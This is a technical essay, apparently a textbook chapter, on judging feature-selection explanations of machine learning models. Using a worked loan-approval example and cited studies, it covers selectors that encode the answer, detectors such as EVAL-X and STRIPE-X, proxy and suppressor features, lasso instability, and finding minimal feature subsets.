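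REAL-X lost seven points on the digits under EVAL-X, although EVAL-X has the same training objective as REAL-X's own predictor. The selector had probably learned to exploit some mistakes specific to that predictor. An auditor should therefore train a new predictor for the check instead of reusing the one that trained the selector.

Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' explanations for 50 X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08. This supports the plausibility of REAL-X's explanations, but the evidence of encoding is the fall in accuracy under EVAL-X.

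### A hidden feature that decides which others matter

Encoding can be much harder to spot than a single odd pixel. Jethani and colleagues describe doctors predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes a heart scan informative, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector that selects the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others looks sensible, but it leaves out troponin, which determined which test was useful.

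They tested this on three synthetic datasets, each with eleven features. One feature determined which of two formulas produced the label. REAL-X selected that feature for every example, while L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of examples, depending on the dataset, and INVASE for 38% to 47%. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features, which made up as much as 10.7% of its selections, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE.

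EVAL-X has to handle every possible subset of features with one model, so it could be inaccurate for some of them. To check this, the researchers trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets of the eleven features. EVAL-X underestimated how well the selected features predicted the label by at most 0.027, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same comparison isn't feasible for images, which have far too many possible subsets.

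### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave the idea a precise form. Let S be the features shown, a their values and y the output. Let E_S be 1 if the selector shows exactly the features in S for an input, and 0 otherwise. An explanation method encodes if, for some explanations that it gives with more than zero probability, y and E_S are dependent given x_S = a. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when two conditions both hold:

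1. P(E_S = 1 | x_S = a) < 1. The values shown don't settle that the selector would show these features.
2. P(y | x_S = a, E_S = 1) ≠ P(y | x_S = a, E_S = 0). Among inputs with these values, the output is distributed differently when the selector shows these features than when it doesn't.

Among applicants with a debt in collections, the lender's selector shows B for half, so the first condition holds. The model refuses all the applicants in that half and approves all the others, so the second condition holds too. A selector that shows A or B depending on the last digit of the application number meets the first condition, because its choice can't be predicted from the values. It fails the second and so doesn't encode, because the digit has nothing to do with the decision.

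A subset that passes the strict sufficiency test in the first section also can't encode the answer. If the values of A and C already guarantee a refusal, the selector's choice of those features adds no information about the answer. Encoding becomes possible when the values shown leave some doubt, as they usually do when we limit an explanation to a few features of a complicated model.

### Weak and strong detection

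Puli and colleagues set two standards for a score that evaluates explanations. The score is a *weak* detector if the explanations with the best possible score never encode. It is a *strong* detector if every explanation method that doesn't encode scores higher than every method that does.

They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one when its score is the average log probability that the predictor gives the true output. A perfect score on the loan model is 0. A predictor that received no features would give every applicant the same 30% chance of refusal and score −0.61. The table shows the scores of five selectors, assuming a perfect EVAL-X predictor. The last two columns belong to STRIPE-X, explained below.

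| What the selector shows | EVAL-X | Information from the choice | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minimal subset for each applicant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The single feature that best predicts each decision | −0.17 | 0.21 | −4.4 |
| Always C | −0.34 | 0 | −0.34 |
| B for refusals, D for approvals | −0.58 | 0.54 | −11.4 |
| Always B | −0.59 | 0 | −0.59 |

The lender's selector scores far below the maximum but slightly above a selector that always shows B, which doesn't encode. The selector in the second row scores higher still. It shows C for every applicant except those with a high balance, no late payment and no debt, for whom it shows A. Given only a high balance, the probability of refusal is 0.6, but this selector shows a high balance only when the model refuses. It encodes, and the refused applicant never learns that a late payment or a debt was also needed.

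That selector is the best possible under EVAL-X if we allow only one feature. Weak detection's guarantee covers only explanations that reach the best score overall, and a limit on length can make that score unattainable. Puli and colleagues confirmed this by limiting REAL-X to one patch in an image task where a colour patch determined which of two animal photographs supplied the label. On every image, REAL-X selected the photograph that supplied the label and left out the colour patch. Training the predictor separately prevents it and the selector from developing a shared code, but a selector with a length limit can still leave out a feature that its choice depends on.

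### Why ROAR misses it

ROAR, which deletes the features a method ranks highest and retrains, isn't even a weak detector. Puli and colleagues prove this with three fair coin flips, a, b and c. The label has a 90% chance of matching a if c is heads, or b if c is tails. The explanation shows a in the first case and b in the second, but never c.

Deleting the flip that the explanation shows leaves c and the flip that didn't count, which together don't predict the label at all. Retraining therefore gives chance accuracy, ROAR's best possible score, even though the explanation leaves out c. The same proof applies to FRESH, which in their account removes the selected inputs altogether, whereas ROAR masks them.

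ROAR would penalise the lender's cruder selector. After the deletion, a retrained classifier could still detect which entry was missing and reproduce every decision, so its accuracy wouldn't fall. The image experiment is consistent with this. An explanation that used position as a code got the worst ROAR score, while the one that hid the colour patch tied with the complete explanation.

### Subtracting the information in the choice

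STRIPE-X, the strong detector that Puli and colleagues propose, subtracts a penalty for encoding from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · φ, where φ = E[I(E_S ; y | x_S = a)].

The mutual information φ measures how much the selector's choice reveals about the output once we have the values shown. It is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode. The user sets the weight α, which was 20 in the paper's experiments and in the table above. A selector that doesn't encode never scores lower than showing no features, which scores −0.61 for the loan model. With a large enough α, every selector that encodes scores lower than that, as both do in the table.

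In the image task, EVAL-X gave a score of −0.41 to the explanation that hid the colour and −0.61 to one that always showed the same photograph and so couldn't encode. STRIPE-X reversed the order, giving them −0.87 and −0.61. The line for that task was −0.69.

Estimating φ requires training another model to predict whether the selector would show these features, both with and without access to the output. If the output improves the prediction, the selector encodes. With α at 20, an error of 0.01 in φ changes the score by 0.2, so a poorly trained model can make a selector appear to encode when it doesn't. The experiments also had few possible selections, such as one of four patches. For a method that picks 51 of an image's 1,024 pixels, almost every image may have its own selection, which would make φ much harder to estimate.

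Errors in EVAL-X can instead lead it to give high scores to selections that give away the answer. Puli and colleagues describe a predictor that wrongly outputs 1 whenever it receives only one particular noise feature, and 0 whenever it receives only another. A selector could then get a perfect score by choosing whichever noise feature produces the right answer.

### Encoding in a language model's explanations

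A language model that lists the words behind its answer has already processed the whole text, so its choice of words can also encode the answer. Puli and colleagues tested Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, on 10,000 artificial film reviews. The first sentence of each review gave one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and the second either confirmed this or said to swap the adjectives.

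One review called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow", and Llama 3 gave "hollow" as its explanation. When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, the model gave "resplendent". On more than 70% of the reviews, it picked the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, which assigned the adjectives to the day and the film.

The explanations looked informative because their EVAL-X score was −0.50, better than the −0.69 for no features. But their φ was 0.114, which lowered the STRIPE-X score to −2.78. The word-deletion test from the previous section would probably miss the omission, because deleting "hollow" removes the only description of the film and could easily change the answer.

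The prompt instructed the model to include every word it had looked at, and Puli and colleagues present the omission as a failure to follow that instruction. But the prompt also called for "as few words as possible", which favors leaving words out. The result comes from one model and one prompt, and covers only the five most common selections. It is good evidence that such explanations can encode, but it doesn't show how often they do in ordinary use.

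### Could the positions of the pixels explain the retraining result?

Carter and colleagues retrained networks on 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image. The previous section did not establish whether these networks learned from the colours of those pixels or from their positions.

An identity from Rong and colleagues separates the two sources. If C is the class, M the pattern of kept and removed pixels and x′ the masked image, then

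I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is everything the masked image reveals about the class. The right side has three terms: what the pixel values add once we have the positions, what the positions reveal by themselves, and a correction for what the positions would add to the masked image. When a flat colour fills the gaps, a network can locate the gaps almost without error, so the correction is close to zero and the left side includes almost everything the positions reveal. Carter and colleagues also used a flat colour.

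The retrained networks may therefore have succeeded partly by using the positions of the selected pixels. This is an inference, because Rong and colleagues found such a leak in CIFAR-10 patterns from gradient-based methods, not from BackSelect.

We could test this by training a network on black-and-white maps of the selected positions. Accuracy near chance (10%) would rule out the positions as the explanation. High accuracy would show that the positions could be enough, but not that the retrained networks used them. To check whether they did, we could keep the positions and fill them with colours from an image of another class. If a retrained network still predicted the original class, it was using the positions.

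Another way to avoid the leak is to replace the selected pixels without leaving gaps in the image. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) starts from deliberately altered images and restores the selected pixels to their clean values. It argues that this makes any leak through the mask negligible.

### The check to run

Testing only whether the positions of the selected features predict the label is not a reliable way to detect encoding. Suppose a selector gives each loan applicant one minimal subset, which is {A,C} or {B,C} for refusals and {C} or {A,B} for approvals. The names of the features reveal every decision, so the test would report encoding, but the values of those features also reveal every decision, so nothing is hidden. In the coin example, the choice between a and b reveals only c, which doesn't predict the label by itself,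 so the test would miss the encoding.

We need to compare what the choice and the values predict together with what the values predict alone. The definition suggests a simple way to do this:

1. Train a predictor of the model's output on randomly masked inputs, as in EVAL-X.
2. Train another predictor on the explanations that the selector produces.
3. Give both predictors the same new explanations and compare the average log probability that each assigns to the model's output.
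4. Repeat the comparison with a fixed subset for every input, which can't encode, to see how large a gap training errors produce.

With perfect predictors, the two averages are equal exactly when the selector doesn't encode. They are −0.58 and 0 for the lender's selector, and both are 0 for a selector that shows minimal subsets. The comparison should use log probabilities because accuracy can be high even when a selector encodes. The best single-feature selector for the loan model encodes, yet EVAL-X classifies every applicant correctly from that selector's explanations, since a 0.6 probability of refusal counts as a refusal. Puli and colleagues found the same in simulations, where several encoding methods matched the best possible accuracy.

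The auditor can use the same masked-input predictor for every selector, but must train the other predictor separately for each one. Puli and colleagues report times for their full experiments, which included STRIPE-X. The simulations took about 10 minutes on an ordinary processor, the image task 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, and the film reviews under two hours, including the time Llama 3 took to write its explanations. For a loan file with forty columns, the running time should be closer to that of the simulations.

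## Separating a used feature from one correlated with it

A selector that picks the same two features, C and D, for every loan applicant can't encode anything in its choice, because the choice never varies. But its explanation still includes D, the absence of an automatic payment, which the model never reads. D is a *proxy feature*, one that predicts the output because it is correlated with a feature the model reads, in this case A, the late payment.

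### How a proxy gets selected

Suppose a model outputs x1 and nothing else, and x2 has a correlation of 0.95 with x1. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of the output from x2 is 0.95 · x2, and the share of the output's variance that it recovers is the square of the correlation:

0.95² = 0.9025, or about 90%.

A method that accepts any subset of features from which it can predict 90% of the output would accept {x2}, even though changing x2 does not change what the model does.

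A proxy can also displace a feature that the model uses. Let the output be x1 + 0.3 · x3, where x3 is independent of x1 and x2 and also has a variance of 1. Taken one at a time, x1 explains 92% of the output's variance, x2 explains 83% and x3 explains 8%. If we report the top two, we get {x1, x2}, which explains no more than x1 alone, while the correct pair, {x1, x3}, explains all of the variance.

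These errors come from measuring how well a feature predicts the output. Conditional removal gave D credit for the same reason. Changing x2 while holding x1 fixed does not change the output.

### Why the lasso keeps one of several correlated features

The lasso is a linear regression that penalises the sum of absolute coefficients. It chooses the coefficients β that minimise

½ · (average squared error) + λ · (|β1| + |β2| + … + |βp|).

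Raising the lasso penalty λ forces more coefficients to exactly zero, and the features that remain are the selected subset. Some people train sparse models this way, and others fit a lasso to an existing model's outputs to explain that model.

If we start with a very high λ and lower it, the first feature to enter is the one most correlated with the output, which is x1 in the example above. As its coefficient grows, x1 explains the part of the output that x2 could have explained, so x2 has less and less left to explain. The part that x3 could explain remains, so x3 enters next and x2 never does.

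The lasso gets this case right because x1 is exactly what the model uses and we assumed unlimited data. The choice is much less certain when two features predict the output about equally well. Suppose two identical features need a total weight of 1. The weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) give the same predictions, and the lasso penalty is 1 for all three. A penalty on squared coefficients would be 1, 0.5 and 1, which favours splitting the weight equally. The lasso has no such preference, so when two features are nearly identical, a slight advantage in the sample decides which one enters first, and the other then has little left to explain. Another sample may reverse the order. *A Stable Lasso* (2025) notes that the lasso may also fail to distinguish an irrelevant feature from relevant ones that it is highly correlated with.

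Statisticians had long observed this behaviour, and Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved it for a simple case. In that case, an outcome depends on a hidden quantity Z and, slightly less, on a visible feature x3. The data contain two copies of Z, each with the same small amount of noise. As the sample grows, the lasso almost always selects one of the copies first and x3 second, and each copy comes first about half the time.

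This is a problem for stability selection, a common remedy that runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the features it selects often. Each copy of Z appears in about half of the runs and x3 in nearly all of them, so x3 ranks higher even though it is the weaker feature. With ten copies, each would appear in about a tenth of the runs.

Some proofs that a method finds the right features assume this difficulty away. For example, *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (Ruan, Liu and Jordan, 2025) proves that the best solution of its method selects exactly the relevant features if these are statistically independent of the irrelevant ones. That result doesn't apply to A and D, because they aren't independent.

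### Four genes out of seventy

Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz (2026), in *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection*, measured how unstable lasso selection can be on real data. They used measurements of 70 genes from 144 breast cancer patients, 48 of whom had a metastasis or died. A lasso for time-to-event data selected four of the genes.

They then fitted a model with only those four genes, used it to simulate 500 new sets of outcomes for the same patients, and ran the lasso on each with the same λ. No other gene affected the simulated outcomes, but the lasso selected exactly those four in only 3 of the 500 runs. It selected an average of 5.9 genes per run. Of the original four, it selected PRC1 in 78.4% of the runs and QSCN6L1 in 48.6%.

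Schemet and her co-authors think it plausible that some of the changes happened because the lasso swapped one correlated feature for another. One of the four genes, IGFBP5.1, has a correlation of 0.978 with another column, IGFBP5, and PRC1 has correlations above 0.8 with two other genes. But the lasso also tends to add irrelevant features when λ is chosen for accurate prediction. In their separate simulations, where they knew which features were relevant, it selected an average of 3.7 relevant features and 5.9 irrelevant ones.

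If a hospital deploys the four-gene model, that model uses those four genes, because they are the only ones in its formula. But because the selection is unstable, another group of patients would probably have produced a model with different genes. We therefore can't conclude from the list that these genes, rather than ones correlated with them, matter to the disease.

### A feature the model needs that predicts nothing

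The opposite error is to dismiss a feature because it has no relation to the outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a short example. Let s be the signal we want and d a disturbance unrelated to it, and suppose that the model receives

x1 = s + d and x2 = d.

The model x1 − x2 recovers s exactly. If s and d have equal variance, x1 alone recovers 50% of the variance of s, and x2 alone recovers none. A feature like x2, which improves a prediction but does not predict the target on its own, is called a *suppressor variable*.

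*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may use age to judge whether a reading is high for the patient's age. Age then gets a substantial weight, and a doctor who sees it may conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

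A suppressor's weight can exceed the informative feature's. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes cases where it is more than twice as large. In the two-feature problem that Haufe and colleagues analyse, the suppressor's weight is c · s1/s2 times the informative feature's in magnitude, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, x1 and x2, and s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of that noise. If c is 0.9 and s1 is three times s2, the suppressor gets 2.7 times the weight.

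Haufe and colleagues list many popular methods that assign importance to suppressors, including LIME, Shapley values and shuffling. They regard this as a failure, since people take an important feature to be one associated with the outcome. Removal tests don't detect this failure, because deleting x2 does make the model less accurate. The benchmark in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) likewise defines an important feature as one statistically related to the outcome, and many popular methods perform poorly on it.

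That definition suits someone looking for causes or symptoms of a disease. For someone asking what the model uses, crediting x2 is correct, because changing x2 while holding x1 fixed changes the output. Haufe and colleagues question whether "using a feature" means anything here, since the output x1 − x2 is statistically independent of x2, and changing the disturbance in the real world would not change the output. The two observations are compatible, since the model's prediction stays the same if a patient grows older and their blood pressure rises by the normal amount, but changes if a clerk enters the wrong age.

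The difference matters when the feature is a protected one, such as sex. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model with weight on sex may be exploiting it or removing its effect from another feature. An auditor who finds the weight has shown that the model relies on sex, but still needs to find out which of the two it is doing.

The table compares the two kinds of feature with A and D in the loan model.

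| Feature | Correlation with the output | Does changing it alone change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy: x2, when the model outputs x1 | 0.95 | No |
| Suppressor: x2, when the model outputs x1 − x2 | 0 | Yes |
| A, late payment | 0.44 | Yes, for some applicants |
| D, no automatic payment | 0.35 | No |

Correlation barely separates A from D, and it gets the first two rows backwards. The Pattern approach, one remedy that Haufe and colleagues recommend, relates a linear model's output to each feature separately. It correctly gives the suppressor no credit as a predictor of the outcome, but it would give the proxy in the first row 95% as much credit as x1. The approach describes the data, so it can't replace a test that changes the features.

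### Testing the group and then its members

To find out which of several correlated features a finished model uses, we can test them together and then separately:

1. Group the features that are strongly correlated. Also try to predict each feature from all the others, because several features together may predict one that none of them predicts well alone.
2. Replace a whole group at once with the values of another real applicant, and count how many decisions change.
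3. If some do, change one member of the group while holding everything else fixed, including the other members. Repeat this for each member.
4. Check how often the combinations created in step 3 occur in real data.

Faletto and Bien use the same grouping idea to fix stability selection. They count the runs in which the lasso selects at least one member of a group, so two copies of Z no longer split the count. Their method then averages the members into one feature. This helps prediction, but step 3 is still needed to show which member an existing model uses.

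The group test has to come first because features that can substitute for each other may show no effect when changed one at a time, as happened with the late payment and the debt in collections. But grouping by correlation would miss that pair, because the two features are independent in the data and would be in different groups.

In the loan data, A and D form a group, while B and C stand alone. If we replace A and D together with another applicant's values, 20% of the decisions change, so the model uses at least one of them. Now suppose the auditor can't see the formula and wants to rule out a rival, (D or B) and C, using only past decisions. The two formulas disagree only if three things are true:

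- C holds, because otherwise both formulas grant the loan.
- B does not hold, because otherwise both refuse it.
- A differs from D.

The share of such applicants is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 400 in 10,000. About 200 of them have both a late payment and an automatic payment, and the model refuses them all. The other 200 have neither, and the model grants them all a loan. All 400 decisions follow A. The other 9,600 applications can't help decide between the two formulas, however accurately either formula reproduces the model's decisions on them.

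A small sample may contain none of the useful cases. With 50 applicants, the chance of that is 0.96^50, or 13%. If D matched A for 99.9% of applicants instead of 90%, there would be only 4 useful cases in 10,000, and a sample of 1,000 would have a 67% chance of containing none. Mistakes in the files can help, because the model's decision depends on what the file records. If a clerk recorded an automatic payment that didn't exist, the decision on that file still shows which column the model used.

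An auditor who can run the model can create such cases instead of waiting for them. Of 10,000 applications, about 4,000 have C but not B. Switching only A in each of these changes every decision, and switching only D changes none.

Most of these altered files, however, combine A and D in an unusual way. At 90% agreement, one real applicant in ten has such a combination. At 99.9%, only one in a thousand does, so a trained model would have had very few examples to learn from, and its response could be an accident of extrapolation, like those Hooker and Mentch found in regions where they had no data. The same limit applies to continuous features. If x1 and x2 are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation of x1 at any given x2 is about 0.31 of its overall value. We can move x1 by that much and keep the input realistic. At a correlation of 0.999, the figure is 0.045.

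### Features that never differ

If D always equalled A, the formulas "(A or B) and C" and "(D or B) and C" would give the same decision for every applicant. More data would not help tell them apart, because every new file would also fit both.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, reduces the problem to two yes-or-no inputs. If only (0,0) and (1,1) can occur, and they need different decisions, then either input alone determines the decision, so there are two rival minimal subsets. If (0,1) and (1,0) can also occur, and the decision follows the first input, then the first input is necessary and the second is not. Bassan and colleagues' proof that a whole model has a single minimal subset therefore depends on every combination being possible, and rival subsets can arise only when some combinations are missing.

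The missing combinations also matter for a trained classifier. Simas divided images of handwritten digits into sixteen blocks, each with four possible values, and tested a model built from decision trees. On 510 distinct test images, eleven blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction. Over all 4¹⁶ combinations (about 4.3 billion), fifteen were needed. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas gives a pair of inputs that look the same without that block but get different predictions. The model therefore relies on those four blocks, although the test images alone would have suggested otherwise.

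Constructed inputs can show which column a model uses even when two columns have always been identical. In the loan model, the decision changes when we switch A and leave D unchanged, so the model uses A. This result describes how the model treats a kind of file that has never existed, which matters if such files might appear later. Suppose the lender offers a discount for automatic payments and many late payers sign up. A model that uses A would keep rejecting them, but a model that uses D would start approving them even though their payment records had not improved.

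Constructed inputs don't show which feature matters in the world. If A and D have never differed, past repayments can't show whether the late payments or the lack of automatic payments led to defaults. The lender would have to change only one of them for real customers and see whether their default rate changed.

### Scoring only what a feature adds

Another way to handle proxies is to credit a feature only for what it adds to the others. Shapley values average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) uses the smallest of these contributions instead.

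In the MinShap paper's example, x2 is x1 plus noise, x3 is x2 plus noise, and the outcome is x3 plus noise. Once x3 is known, x1 and x2 add no information about the outcome. Their Shapley values are still 0.33 and 0.83, compared with 1.83 for x3, because they are informative when added before x3. MinShap instead scores each feature by its smallest contribution across all orderings. These scores are 0 for x1, 0 for x2 and 1 for x3, so it keeps only x3.

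Zheng and Raskutti also compared how consistently different methods selected features across 100 simulated datasets, where a score of 1 means identical selections every time. On a mostly linear task, MinShap scored 0.98, while removing one feature at a time and retraining scored 0.71. The lasso scored 1.00 on two non-linear tasks, but its selections were inaccurate, so consistent selections can still be wrong.

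MinShap measures how well models trained on different features predict an outcome. To audit the lender's model, we would use its decisions as the outcome. Given the other three features, A raises the best possible accuracy from 96% to 100%, and D adds nothing. But if A and D were always equal, neither would add anything to the other, and both would score zero. The method would then drop both features, even though the decisions depend on the pair.

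Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to a language model's input in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*. They divide the input into units, such as retrieved passages or earlier messages, and score each unit by how much information it adds about the output once the other units are known. Repeating a passage therefore can't inflate its importance. However, they prove that two exact copies both score zero, so a fact that appears twice may be missing from the explanation. This conflicts with their illustration, in which two people give the same directions to a café and the explanation should credit the first.

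The evidence that the method improves on simpler ones is weak. In one test on 30 examples with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it got the same average results as removing one unit at a time.

### Repeated facts in a long document

Documents that people give to language models often state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions from an earlier benchmark that had marked where the answers were in long reports, papers and slides. For 19.5% of the 154 questions in their main sample, a required fact also appeared outside the marked location, often in a sentence that repeated a value from a chart. A language model labelled the copies, and two people checked a sample of its labels. They found more missed copies than false ones, so the true rate may be about a third.

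The researchers then tested four models on questions the models had answered correctly. They covered the marked place and asked again, then covered every place where they had found the fact. For comparison, they covered the marked place for facts that seemed to appear only once.

| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct, one place covered | Still correct, every place covered | Still correct, fact with no copies |
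|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

For 41% to 56% of these answers, covering one place made no difference, but covering all of them made the answer wrong. An auditor who covered only the marked chart would correctly find it unnecessary but might wrongly conclude that the model was not using the document. The samples are small, and some answers stayed correct after the full covering because the value was still visible in a figure or logo. Still, covering random lines of the same total area had a far smaller effect, changing 4% to 10% of the answers.

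A sparse linear model can also split a fact's score among its copies. Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite, which repeatedly removes random parts of the text and fits such a model to the results. When a fact had copies, the marked passage got about a third of the score it got without them, but the scores of all the copies added up to about the score of a single passage with no copies. Adding up the scores within a group therefore recovers the fact's importance, just as counting by group repairs stability selection.

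To test a group of passages, the auditor first has to find them. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact, search the document for passages that might repeat it, and check each one before covering it. This had 78% of the effect of covering every copy they had labelled. Covering every passage that contained the same number or phrase removed the answer at least as often, but it covered three times the area, because a figure like "41%" can have several unrelated meanings in one document.

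Even the full test shows only that the answer depends on the fact. Yuan and colleagues stress that covering one copy, the other or both can't show which one the model read. The copies agree, as A and D do for most applicants. The auditor could make them disagree by changing the chart to 87% and leaving the text at 92%. If the model answers 92%, it followed the text in that case. But it may have read both and given the text more weight, so the result doesn't prove that it ignored the chart when the two agreed.

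## Looking for other subsets and other models that do as well

When a document gives the same figure in its text and in a chart, either copy can be enough for a language model's answer. In the loan model, a high card balance likewise leads to a refusal when combined with either a late payment or a debt in collections. In both examples, one model has several minimal subsets. Several models can also be equally accurate but use different features. To predict defaults, for example, one lender's model might use late payments and another's might use automatic payments.

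Finding a second subset of a model's features that does as well as the first is easy to confuse with finding a second model that does as well, because in both cases someone who sees one short list of features may think it is the only possible one. A second subset is further evidence about what the same model uses, but a second model is evidence about the data, and the first model may use none of the features that distinguish the second.

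### What the minimal subsets have in common

The loan applicant with all four features has two minimal subsets, {A,C} and {B,C}. Their intersection, {C}, contains the only feature that appears in every explanation of the refusal. Their union, {A,B,C}, contains every feature that appears in at least one. Neither is a minimal subset, because a high card balance (C) alone doesn't guarantee a refusal, and {A,B,C} still guarantees one if either A or B is removed.

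The model relies on every feature in the union, meaning that for some input, changing that feature alone changes the decision. Take A in {A,C}. If we hold A and C fixed, changing the other features never changes the refusal. If we hold only C fixed, some combination does change it, namely no late payment and no debt in collections. If we put the late payment back into that combination, the refusal must return, because A and C are then both at their original values. The inputs with and without the late payment differ only in A and get different decisions.

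The same argument works if we fill in the missing features with fixed values or independent draws. It fails for conditional draws, which can make D look essential even though the model never reads it.

The reverse doesn't hold. A feature can be missing from every minimal subset for one input and still matter for another, as in the classifier by Huang and colleagues described earlier.

The intersection can also be empty. A second lender might refuse anyone with at least three of forty adverse facts. If an applicant has all forty, any three of them form a minimal subset, so there are 9,880 minimal subsets, with no feature common to all of them. No single fact is necessary for this refusal, so an auditor who reported only the intersection would list no features, even though the model relies on all forty.

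Looking for the smallest subset, as Refaeli and colleagues do, doesn't guarantee a single answer either. {A,C} and {B,C} both have two features, and the second lender's 9,880 subsets all have three, so even a perfect search would have to choose arbitrarily among subsets of the same size.

### Why searching for separate subsets can miss a feature

As an earlier section showed, Carter and colleagues' search for separate subsets can return {B,C} and stop without reporting the late payment.

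Their claim that the values responsible for the decision must lie within the collection rests on a proof that removing every subset in it changes the decision. The proof is correct for the loan model, since removing B and C does lead to a loan. But this happens because {A,C} also contains C. The collection has to include at least one feature from every minimal subset of the loan model, but not every feature in those subsets.

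For the second lender, the search would find 13 separate subsets of three facts each, with one fact left over. The report would show those 13 of the 9,880 three-fact subsets, and would omit the leftover fact only because of how the search broke ties.

Carter and colleagues require that the subsets share no features, so that the search stays manageable and the user doesn't get a huge list. This does no harm when the alternatives are in fact separate, as in their example of a model that takes the maximum of several functions, each of which uses a separate group of features. If a review praises a beer's aroma in two sentences, either of which would be enough for a high rating, the search can report both. The search has trouble when two explanations share a feature, which happens whenever a model requires one fact plus any of several others.

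### Finding subsets that overlap

We can find overlapping subsets by removing one feature of a known subset at a time. Any other minimal subset must lack at least one member of the subset we already have. Otherwise it would contain that whole subset and wouldn't be minimal. For the loan applicant, with zeros as replacements, the search goes as follows:

1. Search all four features and find {B,C}.
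2. Remove only B and search A, C and D. This finds {A,C}.
3. Remove only C. The remaining features, A, B and D, give an output of 0, so there is nothing to find.
4. Return to step 2, where B was already missing, and remove a member of {A,C} as well. Without B and A, the output is 0. Without B and C, it is also 0.

Every branch has ended, so {A,C} and {B,C} are the only minimal subsets. This follows only if removing more features can never bring the refusal back. That is true of the loan model with zeros, and of any model under the strict test, where all combinations of the missing values must preserve the output. It isn't always true of a neural network with a fixed replacement, as we saw with BackSelect, so a branch could end too early.

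The time needed to list all the minimal subsets depends mainly on how many there are, because each one takes at least one search. Listing two is easy, and listing the second lender's 9,880 would be tedious but possible. If that lender instead refused people with at least twenty of the forty facts, an applicant with all forty would have about 138 billion minimal subsets, the most that any model with forty features can have. At a thousand subsets per second, listing them would take more than four years. The list would also be a poor explanation, since it could be replaced by "any twenty of these forty facts".

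Looking for the union directly takes less computation. We run the remove-and-verify loop described earlier once for each feature, leaving that feature until last. The loop then tends to keep the feature if it can take part in an explanation. For the loan applicant, leaving A until last gives {A,C}, leaving B until last gives {B,C}, and leaving D until last still frees D. Forty features take forty runs of forty questions each, or 1,600 in total. Keeping a feature proves that it belongs to the union, but a feature freed when left until last may also belong, because another order of the remaining features might have kept it.

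### Dividing the credit among the features

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which we could restore the features. This gives every feature a share of the credit, so we don't have to choose one subset.

When we use zeros as replacements, the refusal appears if we have restored C and at least one of A and B. D never makes a difference, so only the order of the other three matters. Restoring C brings about the refusal in four of the six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC and BCA. Restoring A does so only in CAB, and restoring B only in CBA. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for C, 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 0 for D.

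If we select a subset by keeping the top two of these values, we get C and either A or B. A and B are exactly tied, so the choice between them is as arbitrary as it was for BackSelect. Independent draws give about 0.43 to C and 0.13 to each of A and B, so they don't break the tie. Showing all the values is better than cutting the list, because the reader can at least see that A and B are tied.

A small Shapley value may mean that a feature has little effect or that another feature can stand in for it. Suppose a second applicant has a late payment (A) and a high balance (C) but no debt in collections (B). A and C then get 1/2 each. Adding a debt in collections to the file lowers the late payment's share from 1/2 to 1/6, although the model treats late payments exactly as before. Removing A and B together overturns the refusal, which shows that here B was standing in for A.

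### Two rules that are right equally often

Now suppose the lender wants to predict who will default and is still deciding which model to use. One candidate is the original rule, (A or B) and C. The other replaces A, the late payment, with D, the absence of an automatic payment, to give (D or B) and C. As we saw in the previous section, the two rules give different predictions for 4% of applicants.

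Suppose a coin toss decides whether each person in the 4% defaults, and both rules are right about everyone else. Each rule is then right about 98% of applicants: the other 96% and about half of the 4%. No model can do better with these features, because none can predict the coin toss. Yet one rule uses late payments but not automatic payments, and the other does the reverse.

Two more rules do equally well. The 4% consists of people with both a late payment and an automatic payment, and people with neither. Any prediction for either group is right half the time, so a rule that predicts default for both groups, (A or D or B) and C, is also right 98% of the time. So is a rule that predicts default for neither group, ((A and D) or B) and C. Both rules use all four features.

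The lender can find out what the data require by leaving out features and looking for the most accurate rule that remains.

| Features left out | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| A | 98% |
| D | 98% |
| A and D | 80% |
| B | 93.5% |
| C | 70% |

Any rule with 98% accuracy has to use B, C and at least one of A and D. So if a lender keeps its formula secret but shows that it is right about 98% of these applicants, we know that the formula relies on the debt in collections and the card balance. To find out whether it also relies on late payments, we would need to run it on altered files or see its decisions on the 4%.

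### Rashomon sets and model reliance

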